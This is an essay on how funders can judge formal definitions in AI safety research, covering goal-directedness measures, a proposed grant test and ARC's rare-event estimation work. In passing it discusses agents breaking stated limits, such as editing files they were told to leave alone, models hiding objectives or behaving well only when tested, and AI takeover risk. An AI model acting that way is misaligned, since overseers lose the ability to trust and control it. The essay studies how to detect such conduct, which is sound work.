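Lipton and Steinhardt admit that strict reviewing can do harm by keeping original ideas, which are often speculative, out of print. The 2012 paper that set off the boom in deep learning combined several techniques without testing each one separately, and some later proved unnecessary. Those tests would have taken a great deal of computing time, and the delay would probably not have been worth it. They therefore offer their advice as strong guidance that authors should set aside if a good idea can't be shared otherwise.

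Formal definitions can seem useless for much longer than that. In *An Investigation of the Laws of Thought* (1854), the mathematician George Boole tried to express correct reasoning as algebra. If x stands for "sheep" and multiplication means "and", then x × x = x, because things that are sheep and sheep are just sheep. Among ordinary numbers, only 0 and 1 satisfy this rule. Logicians improved the algebra, but engineers had almost no use for it for about 80 years. Then Claude Shannon showed in his 1937 master's thesis that the same algebra describes electrical switches, with 0 and 1 standing for their two positions. This let engineers simplify a circuit on paper before building it, and Boole's algebra became part of the basis of digital computing.

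A funder in 1900 who saw that nobody could build anything with Boole's algebra would have been wrong to conclude that nobody ever would. Judging the algebra by its stated purpose would not have helped, because it proved most useful in circuits, not in the study of thought. Even so, Boole is a poor argument for funding every unused formalism. People remember his algebra because it succeeded, and AI safety may not have 80 years. If the lag averages 80 years, the earlier formula gives a 24 per cent chance of arriving in time when the need arises in 25 years on average, and a 6 per cent chance when it arises in five on average.

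Boole's work would have passed the vacuity check from the start, since his rule excludes nearly all of ordinary arithmetic. That check is the safest one to apply early, because a definition that fits every possible system will still do so in 50 years. A funder can therefore ask for a better definition before paying. A finding that sound mathematics has no application is much less permanent, because it may depend on what engineers are building at the time.

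## Milestones and predictive tests for a definition

A definition can pass the checks for deletion, vacuity and sensitivity and still help nobody, so a funder also needs signs of progress that it can name in advance. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave a good starting point in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), where he discussed how scientists replace a vague everyday concept with an exact one. He made four demands on the replacement:

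- similarity: people can use it in most of the cases where they used the old concept;
- exactness: explicit rules say how to use it;
- fruitfulness: it helps people state many general truths, either laws about the world or theorems;
- simplicity: it is as simple as the other three demands allow.

Carnap accepted that a good definition can depart somewhat from ordinary usage. People once called whales fish because they live in the sea. Zoologists use a narrower concept of fish that excludes whales, and they can say much more about cold-blooded animals with gills than about everything that swims. So a funder shouldn't reject a definition of deception just because it reclassifies a few familiar cases. Carnap ranked simplicity last, mainly as a way to choose between definitions that do equally well on his other criteria.

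His demands apply to a finished concept, but a funder has to judge an unfinished one. A funder can turn those demands into five milestones, ordered from the weakest sign that a definition is useful to the strongest: the definition sorts agreed cases correctly, it yields a result nobody expected, researchers can compute it on a real system, it predicts new behaviour better than an informal guess, and people other than its authors use it. A definition may reach these milestones in a different order or skip some.

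### What counts for each milestone, and how to fake it

Correctly sorting cases that people already agree on is the weakest evidence for a definition, because almost any competent applicant can do this within a few months, often before applying. The applicant can also cheat by choosing the cases after writing the definition, which the funder can prevent by asking a critic to choose them. Another way to cheat is to add an exception for every awkward case. Judging definitions partly on their simplicity helps with this, since a definition with nine exceptions for ten cases does little more than list the cases.

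An unexpected result is better evidence, because it shows that the definition contains more than its authors deliberately put in. For example, theorists found that semantic security was equivalent to a requirement that looked quite different. Applicants can fake surprise by building the conclusion into the definition and then proving it. To guard against this, a funder can ask a few outside researchers at the start to put probabilities on the main open questions. If they gave a theorem a 10 per cent chance, a proof of it would count as unexpected. But nobody can promise an unexpected result by a given date, so requiring one is a poor condition for renewal after one year.

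The next milestone is to compute the definition on a real system. In *Learning Theory*, a research agenda for applicants, UK AISI asks for guarantees about agents that can run on the largest present-day hardware, rather than "theoretical proxies such as Solomonoff inductors". (A Solomonoff inductor is an ideal predictor that considers every possible program, so no computer can run one.) The wait varies widely. Researchers tried Ward's definition of deception on language models in the year it came out, while logical induction still has no practical version after ten years. Researchers who fake this milestone usually compute something easier and give it the same name, so a funder should ask which clauses of the definition the program checks. The group that tested Ward's definition, for example, measured belief but argued only informally for intention.

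Dewey applied a test of this kind when he asked whether any complete mathematical description of reasoning had helped with a real AI system. He thought that if such descriptions were going to help with advanced AI, some should already help with existing systems, especially if advanced AI resembles today's. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI was a useful source of ideas, but he considered this a much weaker case for HRAD than the one MIRI was making. His test is fair for theories meant for systems like today's, but a theory meant for very different machines could fail it and still be right. Dewey also allowed that too few people might have tried to use such descriptions.

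A definition passes a predictive test if forecasts based on it, written down beforehand, beat those from a simpler method. Researchers can run such a test within months of being able to compute the definition, but a pass is easy to fake. Applicants can compare their forecasts with a weak baseline, or measure many outcomes and report only the one that worked. If a useless definition has a 5 per cent chance of appearing to predict any one outcome, and the outcomes are independent, a group that tries 20 of them has a 64 per cent chance of at least one apparent success.

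Use by outsiders is the strongest sign that a definition is useful, because they suffer the consequences if it fails. The best evidence is a decision someone made differently because of the definition. A citation in an introduction does not count, and neither does use by a former colleague or by a group that the same funder pays to use it. The US Census Bureau used differential privacy within two years of its definition, but semantic security took 15 to 20 years to influence practice. A short grant will therefore often end before this evidence is available.

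### A measure of goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) shows how far good work on a definition can get in two years. It starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better an observer can predict the system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given goal instead of choosing at random.

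To calculate it, the observer needs a model of how something with that goal would behave, and the model has to cover clumsy agents as well as perfect ones. For each average score that an agent could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it. Entropy measures randomness, and choosing the policy with the most entropy avoids assuming anything about the agent beyond its goal and its level of success. The measure is then:

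MEG_U(π) = max over π* of E_π[ Σ_D ( log π*(D | what the agent observes) − log(1/n_D) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual policy, U is the utility function that represents the goal, and π* is one of the model policies. The sum runs over the system's decisions D, and n_D is the number of options at decision D. The observer uses whichever π* predicts the system best.

In the first example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese to its left or right, and heads for the cheese 80 per cent of the time.

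1. The suspected goal gives 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. The model mouse heads for the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β). If β is 0 it chooses at random, and if β is large it almost never misses.
3. The best prediction comes from β = log 2, which makes the probability 80 per cent.
4. The average log probability of the mouse's choices is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 ≈ −0.50. For a random guess it is log 0.5 ≈ −0.69.
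5. MEG is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. On that reading, 20 choices by the mouse that finds the cheese 80 per cent of the time, which scores 0.193, would typically favour cheese-seeking over choosing at random by about 47 to 1, because e^(20 × 0.193) ≈ 47.

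MEG sorts most of the agreed cases correctly. Random behaviour scores zero, a uniquely optimal policy gets the highest possible score, and no system is goal-directed towards something it can't affect. Oddly, a mouse that runs away from the cheese 80 per cent of the time also scores 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues point this out and say a minus sign could mark such cases.

They also avoid the problem that any behaviour maximises some utility function, because the observer chooses which variables the function may depend on, such as where the cheese ends up, and can leave out the system's own movements.

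Their most surprising theorem concerns distant goals. If a system can influence next week's events only through the state of the world tomorrow, it must be at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's state as towards next week's events, provided the observer considers every possible utility function over each. Evaluators can therefore find evidence of a distant plan without waiting for it to unfold. This would matter a great deal for detecting long-term goals in AI systems, though a description of tomorrow's state that included everything relevant would be enormous.

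### What the experiments showed

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG on a 4 by 10 grid. An agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right without stepping on a cliff along the top edge, while wind sometimes pushes it upwards. They made the task easier by adding goal squares, and measured an optimal agent's MEG each time. They calculated one score for the true goal and another by training a small neural network to search for the goal that best explained the agent's behaviour.

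| Length of goal region (squares) | Score for the true goal | Score for the best goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Success at an easy task is weak evidence of trying, because many policies succeed. The score for the true goal therefore drops as the goal region grows, although at one point it rises from 16.8 to 18.9. The other score stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and so looks strongly directed towards them. With one goal square, the search found a goal that scored lower than the true one. MacDermott and colleagues warn that this can happen, because the search may get stuck and gives only a lower bound.

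In another experiment, the agent moved at random some of the time. When it did so a tenth of the time, it scored only 2.4 for the true goal, against 37.8 for the optimal agent with one goal square. If the two experiments are comparable, that is a large drop for so little noise. It probably happened because MEG's model agents mostly make mistakes that lose little reward, while this agent was as likely to make a bad move beside the cliff as anywhere else. It scored 26.1 for the best goal found, so a funder would want to know which of the two scores the applicants planned to rely on.

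All of this ran on a personal laptop, but the calculation may be intractable for large problems. It also requires being able to run different policies in the system's environment, so records of past behaviour are not enough. The score also depends on the circumstances in which the observer measures it. Two policies that differ only in their first move can get very different scores if that move takes them to different parts of the grid.

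The last limitation means that MEG has not reached the predictive milestone, although it is defined in terms of prediction. MEG measures how well a goal accounts for behaviour an observer has already seen. A goal that fits this behaviour may fail to predict what happens when conditions change, and the experiments did not test forecasts of new behaviour.

### From grids to language models

For MEG to be informative about a language model, the observer has to measure effects outside the model's text, such as what happens to the files on a computer that the model controls. MacDermott and colleagues explain that if the utility function can depend on everything the model writes, any model that always gives the same answer to the same input gets the maximum score.

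One of MEG's authors, Tom Everitt, took a different approach a year later. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, objected that earlier measures, including MEG, often equate goal-directedness with performance. An incapable agent that tries hard then looks the same as a capable one that doesn't bother. Their own measure compares what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it used its abilities fully:

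GD = (actual score − random score) / (score at full ability − random score)

Suppose that two blocks picked at random make a tower 15 cm high on average, a model's measuring skills would let it build one 18 cm high, and it builds one 17 cm high. The model scores (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or about 0.67. To estimate what a model could achieve, Everitt and colleagues separately tested each skill the task needs.

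The test covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each measurement of a block's height was noisy, so a careful model would take several. Every model took fewer measurements when finding the height was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Encouragement in the prompt helped only somewhat.

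The models kept roughly the same order across four tasks, so a model's score on one task gives some idea of its rank on another. This is a modest predictive success, but all the tasks involved stacking blocks, and the models are now old. Everitt and colleagues say that establishing the measure's predictive power would take hundreds of tasks in tens of domains.

An observer who measures only behaviour could also easily mistake a model's inaccurate picture of its surroundings for a lack of purpose. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to find its way through grids with walls, and trained small networks to reconstruct its picture of the grid from its internal activity. On average, about 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right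 on the reconstructed one, though some of these matches may be luck, as there are only four possible moves.

Arghal and colleagues also put a useless key in some of the grids. The model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. Anyone who had assumed that the model pursued only the goal in its instructions would have predicted this behaviour poorly. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games.

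Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, think it is a mistake to try to measure goal-directedness objectively. Their objection that MEG gives every possible behaviour the same score when there is no cheese to find is weak, because that score is zero and MacDermott and colleagues treat a low score as a lack of evidence. A much stronger objection is that behaviour doesn't show exactly which goal a mouse has. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They add that when two mice compete, each has to reason about the other's reasoning, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

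They conclude that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. Defenders of MEG can accept most of this, since Dennett's view was always about useful prediction, and so can a funder. But it means that any test must observe the system under new conditions. For example, an observer can tell the mouse's possible goals apart only by swapping the cheese or feeding the mouse first.

None of these three papers applied MEG itself to a language model. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, made MacDermott and colleagues' paper a spotlight in 2024, and later researchers cite it, so the field clearly respects the work. Measured against the milestones, MEG has sorted the agreed cases and led to a surprising theorem, but nobody has yet shown that it works on a system people worry about. That is a good record for two years' work on a hard concept. Arghal and colleagues write that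 there is still no established method for reliably attributing goals to such systems, so a funder could still pay for the next step.

### A test to write into a grant

Suppose a group asks for $600,000 over two years to make a measure like MEG usable on AI agents (language models that carry out tasks with software). The funder wants to know whether the measure can forecast when an agent will break a stated limit to finish its task, for example by editing a file it was told to leave alone. The numbers below are invented, but a funder could adapt them.

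The group develops its measure on eight agents. A separate team, with perhaps $75,000 of the budget, chooses 12 others that the group has not studied. These are built on models from as many developers as possible and include some released after the grant began. The team runs each agent on ordinary tasks and gives the records to the group. It also prepares 50 new situations per agent in which breaking the limit would help. Before the team runs these, the group submits its program and a probability for each of the 600 cases.

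*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) shows one way to choose the new situations. In one test, it inferred a single underlying belief from models' answers to questions about probabilities, then used that belief to predict decisions that had been held back. In others, it fitted its method to two ways of framing the questions and tested it on a third, did the same with subject areas, and then changed both at once. For highly capable models, the predictions explained 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the responses. The grant should likewise change both the wording and the kind of task, because a measure that works only on familiar tasks would not help with new ones.

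A high figure may still mean only that the behaviour was easy to predict, so the forecasts need competition. The separate team submits three sets of its own:

- how often each agent broke limits in the ordinary tasks;
- a forecast from the agent's general ability alone;
- the estimates of a strong language model that has read the same records and been told nothing about the new measure.

The last of these, the informal baseline, is probably the hardest to beat. If a general-purpose model can forecast just as well from the records alone, nobody needs the definition for this purpose.

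The team scores each forecast by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the agent breaks the limit and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 80 per cent has an error of 0.04 if the agent breaks the limit and 0.64 if it does not. The measure passes if its average error is at least 10 per cent below that of the best baseline (for example, 0.18 or less against 0.20) and it beats that baseline on at least nine of the 12 agents.

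A measure no better than the baseline, with a 50 per cent chance of winning on each agent, would win on nine or more of the twelve about 7 per cent of the time. A measure with an 80 per cent chance on each agent would do so about 79 per cent of the time. A pass is therefore about 11 times as likely from the better measure, far above the ratio of 1.8 that the funder in the earlier example needed to change its decision. This depends on the agents being fairly independent, because twelve versions of the same model would provide little more evidence than one.

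The grant agreement should also say what happens next:

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The measure passes both thresholds | Fund the group for three more years without yearly deliverables |
| It passes one threshold | Pay for one repeat with 12 new agents |
| It passes neither | Stop funding the measure and publish the forecasts and outcomes |
| The group can't compute it for the new agents | Treat this as passing neither |

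A second repeat would be a mistake because each attempt gives a useless measure another chance to pass. The last row may seem harsh to theorists whose work needs more time. They should get a different grant whose milestone is a surprising theorem, because a funder learns nothing from a predictive test that everyone expects the work to fail.

The same design would suit a question in UK AISI's agenda. UK AISI asks whether researchers can define a "deceptive-goal indicator", a measurable statistic that goes up when a model is hiding an objective different from the one it was trained for. It also asks whether simple trends could forecast the model size at which the indicator would jump. That would be a real test, because the forecast could be wrong. But it would be difficult to know the right answers, because evaluators could train some models to have a hidden objective but couldn't be sure that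 one that arose by accident would look the same.

### A proof that paid off in months

A predictive test would have missed one of the fastest successes of recent definitional work. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported on COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it had rated Black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, used a different but also reasonable definition of fairness, replying that its ratings were equally accurate for both groups because people with the same rating reoffended at about the same rate.

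By October, two proofs had shown that the definitions conflict. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan (2016) considered three requirements. A score should mean the same probability in each group, people who reoffend should get the same average score in each group, and so should people who don't. They proved that no method can meet all three unless it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate. Alexandra Chouldechova, whose paper appeared in a journal in 2017, derived a similar conflict from a short formula:

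FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the share of people who don't reoffend that the program wrongly flags, and FNR is the share of people who reoffend that it misses. PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and p is the group's rate of reoffending. Suppose that in both groups 70 per cent of flagged people reoffend and the program misses 30 per cent of those who will. The formula then reduces to FPR = 0.3 × p / (1 − p). If half of one group and a quarter of the other reoffend, the program wrongly flags 30 per cent of the people who don't reoffend in the first group and 10 per cent in the second.

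As long as the groups reoffend at different rates and the program's predictions are imperfect, no improvement to the program can make all these rates equal. Because of the proofs, engineers didn't have to look for a score that can't exist, and courts and legislators could see that they had to choose between kinds of fairness. The proofs don't settle which kind matters most, and people still disagree about it.

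The results came quickly because the definitions were simple and people were already arguing over a decision that depended on them. A funder can look for the same conditions in AI safety, where developers and regulators often want a system to meet several loosely stated requirements at once. The funder should count a proof that two requirements conflict as a full success, provided the applicants can name somebody who is trying to meet both.

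### When researchers aim at the test

Any milestone gives researchers a reason to work on whatever it measures, and they can end up working on the measure instead of the problem. This happened in research on small changes to images. In the early 2010s, researchers found that they could make an image classifier fail by altering pixels too slightly for a person to notice. They soon defined robustness to these changes exactly. A classifier is robust on an image if it gives the same answer for every version in which no pixel changes by more than a fixed amount ε. Anyone could use this definition to compute an attack or compare two defences, and researchers published many papers doing so.

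Justin Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked which real attackers this protected anyone from. They found no compelling example of an attacker who had to keep the changes too small to notice. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over, and one trying to get a banned image past a filter can crop it or try other pictures until one gets through. The definition had sorted its cases, been applied to real systems and attracted many outside users, so it would have passed most of the milestones above, but those users were mainly other researchers writing papers about the same definition.

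Paying by milestones is open to a serious objection, which also applies to the model grant. A group could learn to forecast how agents behave in artificial tests while learning little about how they behave in real use. Funding would also shift from definitions with no quick test to definitions with one, regardless of which mattered more.

An exact definition lets other people find out when a claim is false. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted, and broke seven of them wholly or partly. They could do so because the authors had stated exactly what their defences were supposed to withstand. Had the authors claimed only "robustness", they could have replied that the attacks fell outside their claim. Gilmer and colleagues also wanted to keep exact definitions, but they wanted researchers to begin with a realistic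 attacker and describe what that attacker can do.

Dropping milestones doesn't solve the problem, because researchers will then aim at whatever impresses reviewers, which an outsider can't check. Funders can protect themselves better by letting the people who would use a definition choose the outcome it has to predict, and change that outcome between grants. In the model test, these people would be the staff who decide whether to release an agent. Before the funder pays for the forecasts, it should ask them whether a different result would change their decision. If they say no, the test needs a new outcome, even if the measure predicts the old one well.

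## A research programme with a measurable target: the Alignment Research Center

Researchers can sometimes turn a question of definition into a target that anyone can score results against. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) in Berkeley has tried to do this since 2025. Paul Christiano, one of the four advisors who assessed MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy, founded ARC in 2021. One of its central questions has been what counts as an explanation of a neural network's behaviour.

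ARC took its first answer from mathematics, where people often have good reasons to believe unproved statements. For example, nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes, which are pairs such as 11 and 13. But mathematicians know how quickly primes become rarer, and if they assume that one number in a pair being prime is independent of the other being prime, they should expect infinitely many pairs. ARC hoped to invent a formal language for heuristic arguments of this kind and to write explanations of neural networks in it. An explanation could be as long as the network and impossible for people to read, provided a program could use it.

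Nobody had created such a language, and ARC made little progress on one. In 2025 it adopted a more concrete goal. It now asks whether a program that has the explanation can estimate a network's average output better than someone who runs the network on random inputs.

### Three one-in-a-million conditions

In the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025), Eric Neyman starts from a simple plan for making an AI model safe. Developers build a detector that labels each of the model's outputs as catastrophic or not. They then search for kinds of input that set off the detector, and train the model to stop setting it off. At every step they need to know how often the detector fires. The obvious method is to run the model on random inputs and count how many set off the detector, but if catastrophes are rare, the count will be zero.

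Suppose the developers examine the detector and find that it fires only when three conditions hold at once. Each condition holds for one input in a million, and the three are independent:

Chance of a catastrophe: 10^−6 × 10^−6 × 10^−6 = 10^−18
Runs needed to see one by sampling: about 10^18
Runs needed to estimate each condition separately: about 3 × 10^6

At a million runs a second, sampling would take about 32,000 years, and estimating the conditions separately would take three seconds.

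The saving depends on the conditions being independent. If the second and third conditions both held in one of every thousand cases where the first did, the true chance would be 10^−9, a billion times higher than the estimate. Three million runs would almost certainly not reveal this, because the first condition would come up only about three times. The developers have to learn from the model's structure that the conditions are independent, and an explanation in ARC's sense has to show this.

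### The matching sampling principle

ARC uses random sampling as its benchmark because the accuracy of sampling is easy to calculate. The average of N random runs has an expected squared error equal to the output's variance divided by N. If the output is 0 or 1 about equally often, the variance is 0.25, and 10,000 runs give a typical error of half a percentage point.

The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that an estimator which uses structure can always do at least as well. In its main version, for every type of network there is an estimator that works like this:

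1. It receives the network's weights (the numbers that determine what the network computes) and an explanation no longer than roughly the network itself.
2. It also receives a question about the network, chosen at random.
3. It has about as much computing time as N runs of the network would take.
4. It gives an estimate whose squared error, averaged over the possible questions, is no larger than that of N random samples.
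5. It reaches the estimate "mechanistically", by deduction from the network's structure.

If G is the estimate, c the question and M(c, x) the network's output on input x, the accuracy requirement is:

E over c of [(G − average of M(c, x))²] ≤ (1/N) × E over c of [variance of M(c, x)]

ARC added the random question because, if the estimator only had to find one average, the explanation could just be that number. An explanation can't contain the answers to every possible question, so it has to describe something more general about the network.

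For an explanation to be useful, somebody also has to be able to find it. In another version of the principle, a second program builds the explanation while the network is training and takes about as long as the training does. Developers would then pay roughly twice as much for a model they could analyse.

Neyman gives an example of a network with 100 binary inputs, of which only the first ten affect the output. An estimator that uses this fact can try all 1,024 combinations of those ten and get the exact answer. A sampler with 1,024 runs would typically be off by 1.6 percentage points. With only 512 runs, the estimator can check half the combinations and assume that the rest split evenly. If the outputs are like coin flips, its typical error is about half that of a sampler with 512 runs. ARC claims only to match sampling because some networks have little structure to exploit. It hopes that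 an estimator good enough to match sampling everywhere would do far better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Its working rule is never to assume that unchecked behaviour resembles checked behaviour. Suppose a network outputs 1 on a hundred inputs, but the only available explanation suggests an average of 0. A sampler would estimate 1. A mechanistic estimator would count those hundred inputs and keep its estimate of 0 for all the others. A model that behaves well only when it is being tested would fool the sampler in just this way, so the mechanistic estimate is less foolish than it looks. The missing definition does little harm to scoring, since anyone can measure accuracy and compute without it, but it leaves room for argument about whether a winning method supports ARC's theory.

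### What ARC's methods have beaten

ARC's first experiments were on language models. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) describes his work with Gabe Wu on models with one to four layers and about a million parameters. They chose a word, such as "tree", that a model would very rarely rank as its most likely next word, and treated the model ranking it first as the catastrophe. They used a billion runs to check the true probability of this outcome, which was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use about 100,000 runs.

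In their best method based on the model's internals, they ran the model n times, split its internal state just before the output into two parts, and combined every first part with every second part to get n² artificial cases. With 100,000 runs, that is 10 billion cases, but a sorting trick meant they didn't have to go through them one by one. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, much like the three conditions in Neyman's example.

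The method based on the model's internals beat plain sampling but lost to two versions of importance sampling, which draws inputs that make the rare event more likely and then corrects the estimate to account for this. Importance sampling needs no explanation of the model, though both versions used gradients, which measure how a change of input would affect the output. The method based on internals used only the last layer, so Hilton expects better ones to make more use of the earlier layers. ARC had not yet shown that understanding a model's structure was better than choosing inputs well.

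In 2025 ARC moved to simpler problems that it could analyse mathematically. One was to take k random directions in space and estimate how often another random direction is within 90 degrees of all of them. ARC found a mechanistic method that competes with sampling in theory and in practice. It then extended the method to other problems, such as estimating how often a random logical formula is true.

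A bigger step was to estimate the average output of random multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). These are simple neural networks in which each unit adds up weighted signals from the previous layer and replaces a negative total with zero. "Random" means that they are untrained. If a unit's total follows a standard bell curve, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, which can be calculated without running the network. Later layers are harder because their totals are correlated and no longer follow an exact bell curve. ARC therefore carries forward summary numbers called cumulants, which start with the mean and variance and then describe lopsidedness and finer features of the distribution.

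A 2026 paper by Wilson Wu and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) showed that this method beats sampling when the layers are wide. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* acknowledges that the method breaks down as networks get deeper.

Progress on trained networks has been much slower. At the end of 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reported substantial progress on MLPs with two layers, only one of which had been trained. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Mike Winer writes that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial case in which an estimator has to use learned structure. He says good small examples would be a big win, and continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

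### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026 ARC opened its random-network problem to the public in a contest run by the company AIcrowd. Contestants submit a program that receives the weights of a random MLP and estimates the average output of each unit in the last layer. They may use any method, including sampling.

| Round | Units per layer | Layers | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | None |
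| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | $50,000 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | $100,000 |

The computing budget in Phases 1 and 2 equals about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network. A program's score is its squared error multiplied by the fraction of the budget it used, and lower scores are better. That fraction has a minimum value, so using less compute than the minimum doesn't improve the score further. If a program exceeds the budget, the grader replaces its answer with zeros. AIcrowd decides the prizes by running the final entries on networks that nobody has seen, which prevents contestants from tuning their programs to the public ones.

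ARC strongly expected the best methods to avoid sampling, but AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations on sampling. AIcrowd was still re-running the Phase 1 entries when it announced this. Phase 2 closes on 17 October 2026.

The most detailed account of the methods is *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, an unofficial survey of the entries that others had written up. A contestant, jamesrahenry (2026), compiled it with help from a language model. Many leading contestants published nothing, and AIcrowd removed two extraordinarily good scores that nobody had explained. Among the published results, methods that tracked only means and variances scored no better than about 8.6 ten-millionths. Plain sampling scored about 6.5, and one of the best documented entries scored 0.9. That entry ran the network on a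 fixed set of inputs spread very evenly over all directions.

Depth was the main problem for cumulants, because small errors in each layer accumulated over 32 layers. According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, the gain from ARC's third-order method fell from a factor of 46 at four layers to 1.3 at 32. One team compressed the fourth-order information better, which cut the error by 77 per cent relative to ARC's method. Its error was still almost eight times the error from using evenly spread inputs.

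The same team also used cumulants to improve its sampling-style entry. It calculated what the ninth layer should do on average, compared this with what its runs had produced, and used the difference to correct the final estimate, which reduced the error by about 18 per cent. So structural knowledge helps somewhat in deep networks, but so far it works better as a correction than as a replacement for running the network.

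ARC and AIcrowd made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower partly to make cumulant methods more competitive. That makes sense for researchers, who can learn more where a method nearly works. It also brings the networks closer to the proportions of real ones. The ratio of width to depth rose from 8 in Phase 1 to 64 in Phase 2, compared with 128 in GPT-3. But the change makes a mechanistic win weaker evidence for a funder, since ARC had already shown that its methods do well on wide networks. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), an early Phase 2 entry, gives three-quarters of the weight to a method that propagates covariances and a quarter to sampling, and reports that the blend beats either method alone.

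The Alignment Research Center also awards prizes for the best ideas at its discretion, and its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* say it is most interested in mechanistic methods. A funder should therefore look at the accuracy scores before the list of prizewinners.

### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he lost faith in its larger plan. He doubts ARC's founding assumption that every surprising mathematical fact has a reasonably short explanation, which is called the no-coincidence principle. The possible counterexample that worries him most is the Hadamard conjecture. The conjecture is that for every size divisible by four, there is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but he and his colleagues could not find a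 simple reason why it should be.

Matolcsi was more concerned about facts that a model has picked up from its training data. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because people wrote it that way, and nothing inside the model explains why they did. An explanation of the model has to take such facts as given. But if it can also take "the model behaves well when asked to" as given, it won't reveal when a model behaves well only to avoid suspicion. He saw no principled way to separate the facts that can be taken as given from those that need explaining.

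A program looking for explanations could also waste its effort. If a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, a better explanation would derive both facts from gravity, even if nothing in the model connects them. The program could spend its whole budget on physics and never get to the part of the model used to plan deception.

Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, says its position is now much clearer. ARC no longer accepts facts about computation without explanation. For example, given the rules of chess and the programs playing it, it should be possible to work out how much losing a queen reduces a player's chance of winning, more accurately than by playing out games. Only facts about the outside world, such as which words people write, come from data. ARC prefers the simplest such facts that account for a model's performance. "Obama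 follows Barack" is simple, while "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself.

He also thinks ARC no longer needs to decide which details to explain. The explanation should cover all the structure the network has learned, and the estimator can handle the unstructured remainder by using more computing time.

This answers the objection about gravity better than the one about brute facts. ARC can now test its ideas on networks that work entirely inside a computer, where every fact has a computational cause, so it can't blame a failure on messy data. But the models that matter for safety are trained on human writing, and ARC has not yet shown that its preference for simple facts works on them. An ARC researcher conceded to Matolcsi that no realistic safety application can avoid the problem.

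Matolcsi also raises a practical objection. ARC wants to watch a network throughout its training because cryptographers believe that someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that its finished code reveals nothing beyond what it does. But a company may only want to adjust a model it trained years ago, and ARC's method might then require the company to train a new one from scratch.

### Ten per cent or almost zero

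Christiano thinks there is a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing safety methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He considers ARC's approach the most promising single backup. It depends on two assumptions: that everything a neural network does has a good explanation, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. He thinks the first is very likely true and the second is somewhat more likely false than true.

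Overall, he gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. Including smaller benefits, he estimates that its work over the next few years will reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent of its present level, for example from 20 to 19.6 per cent. If all of that reduction came from the 10 per cent chance of success, success would have to lower the risk from 20 to 16 per cent.

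Matolcsi puts the chance that the ambitious plan will work at about zero. He admits that, given the stakes, any higher figure would have made him feel obliged to stay at ARC, so his estimate partly reflects a decision not to base his career on a tiny probability. Christiano has the opposite incentive, since he runs the organisation and was recruiting when he gave his estimate. A funder can learn more from results that would change both men's minds than from simply averaging their estimates.

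### What would justify more money

Success on random networks would do little to answer ARC's original question. A random network has no learned structure, so the estimator needs no explanation, and the explanation in ARC's random problems is empty. These problems test the estimator but not the part of the programme that involves finding and using explanations.

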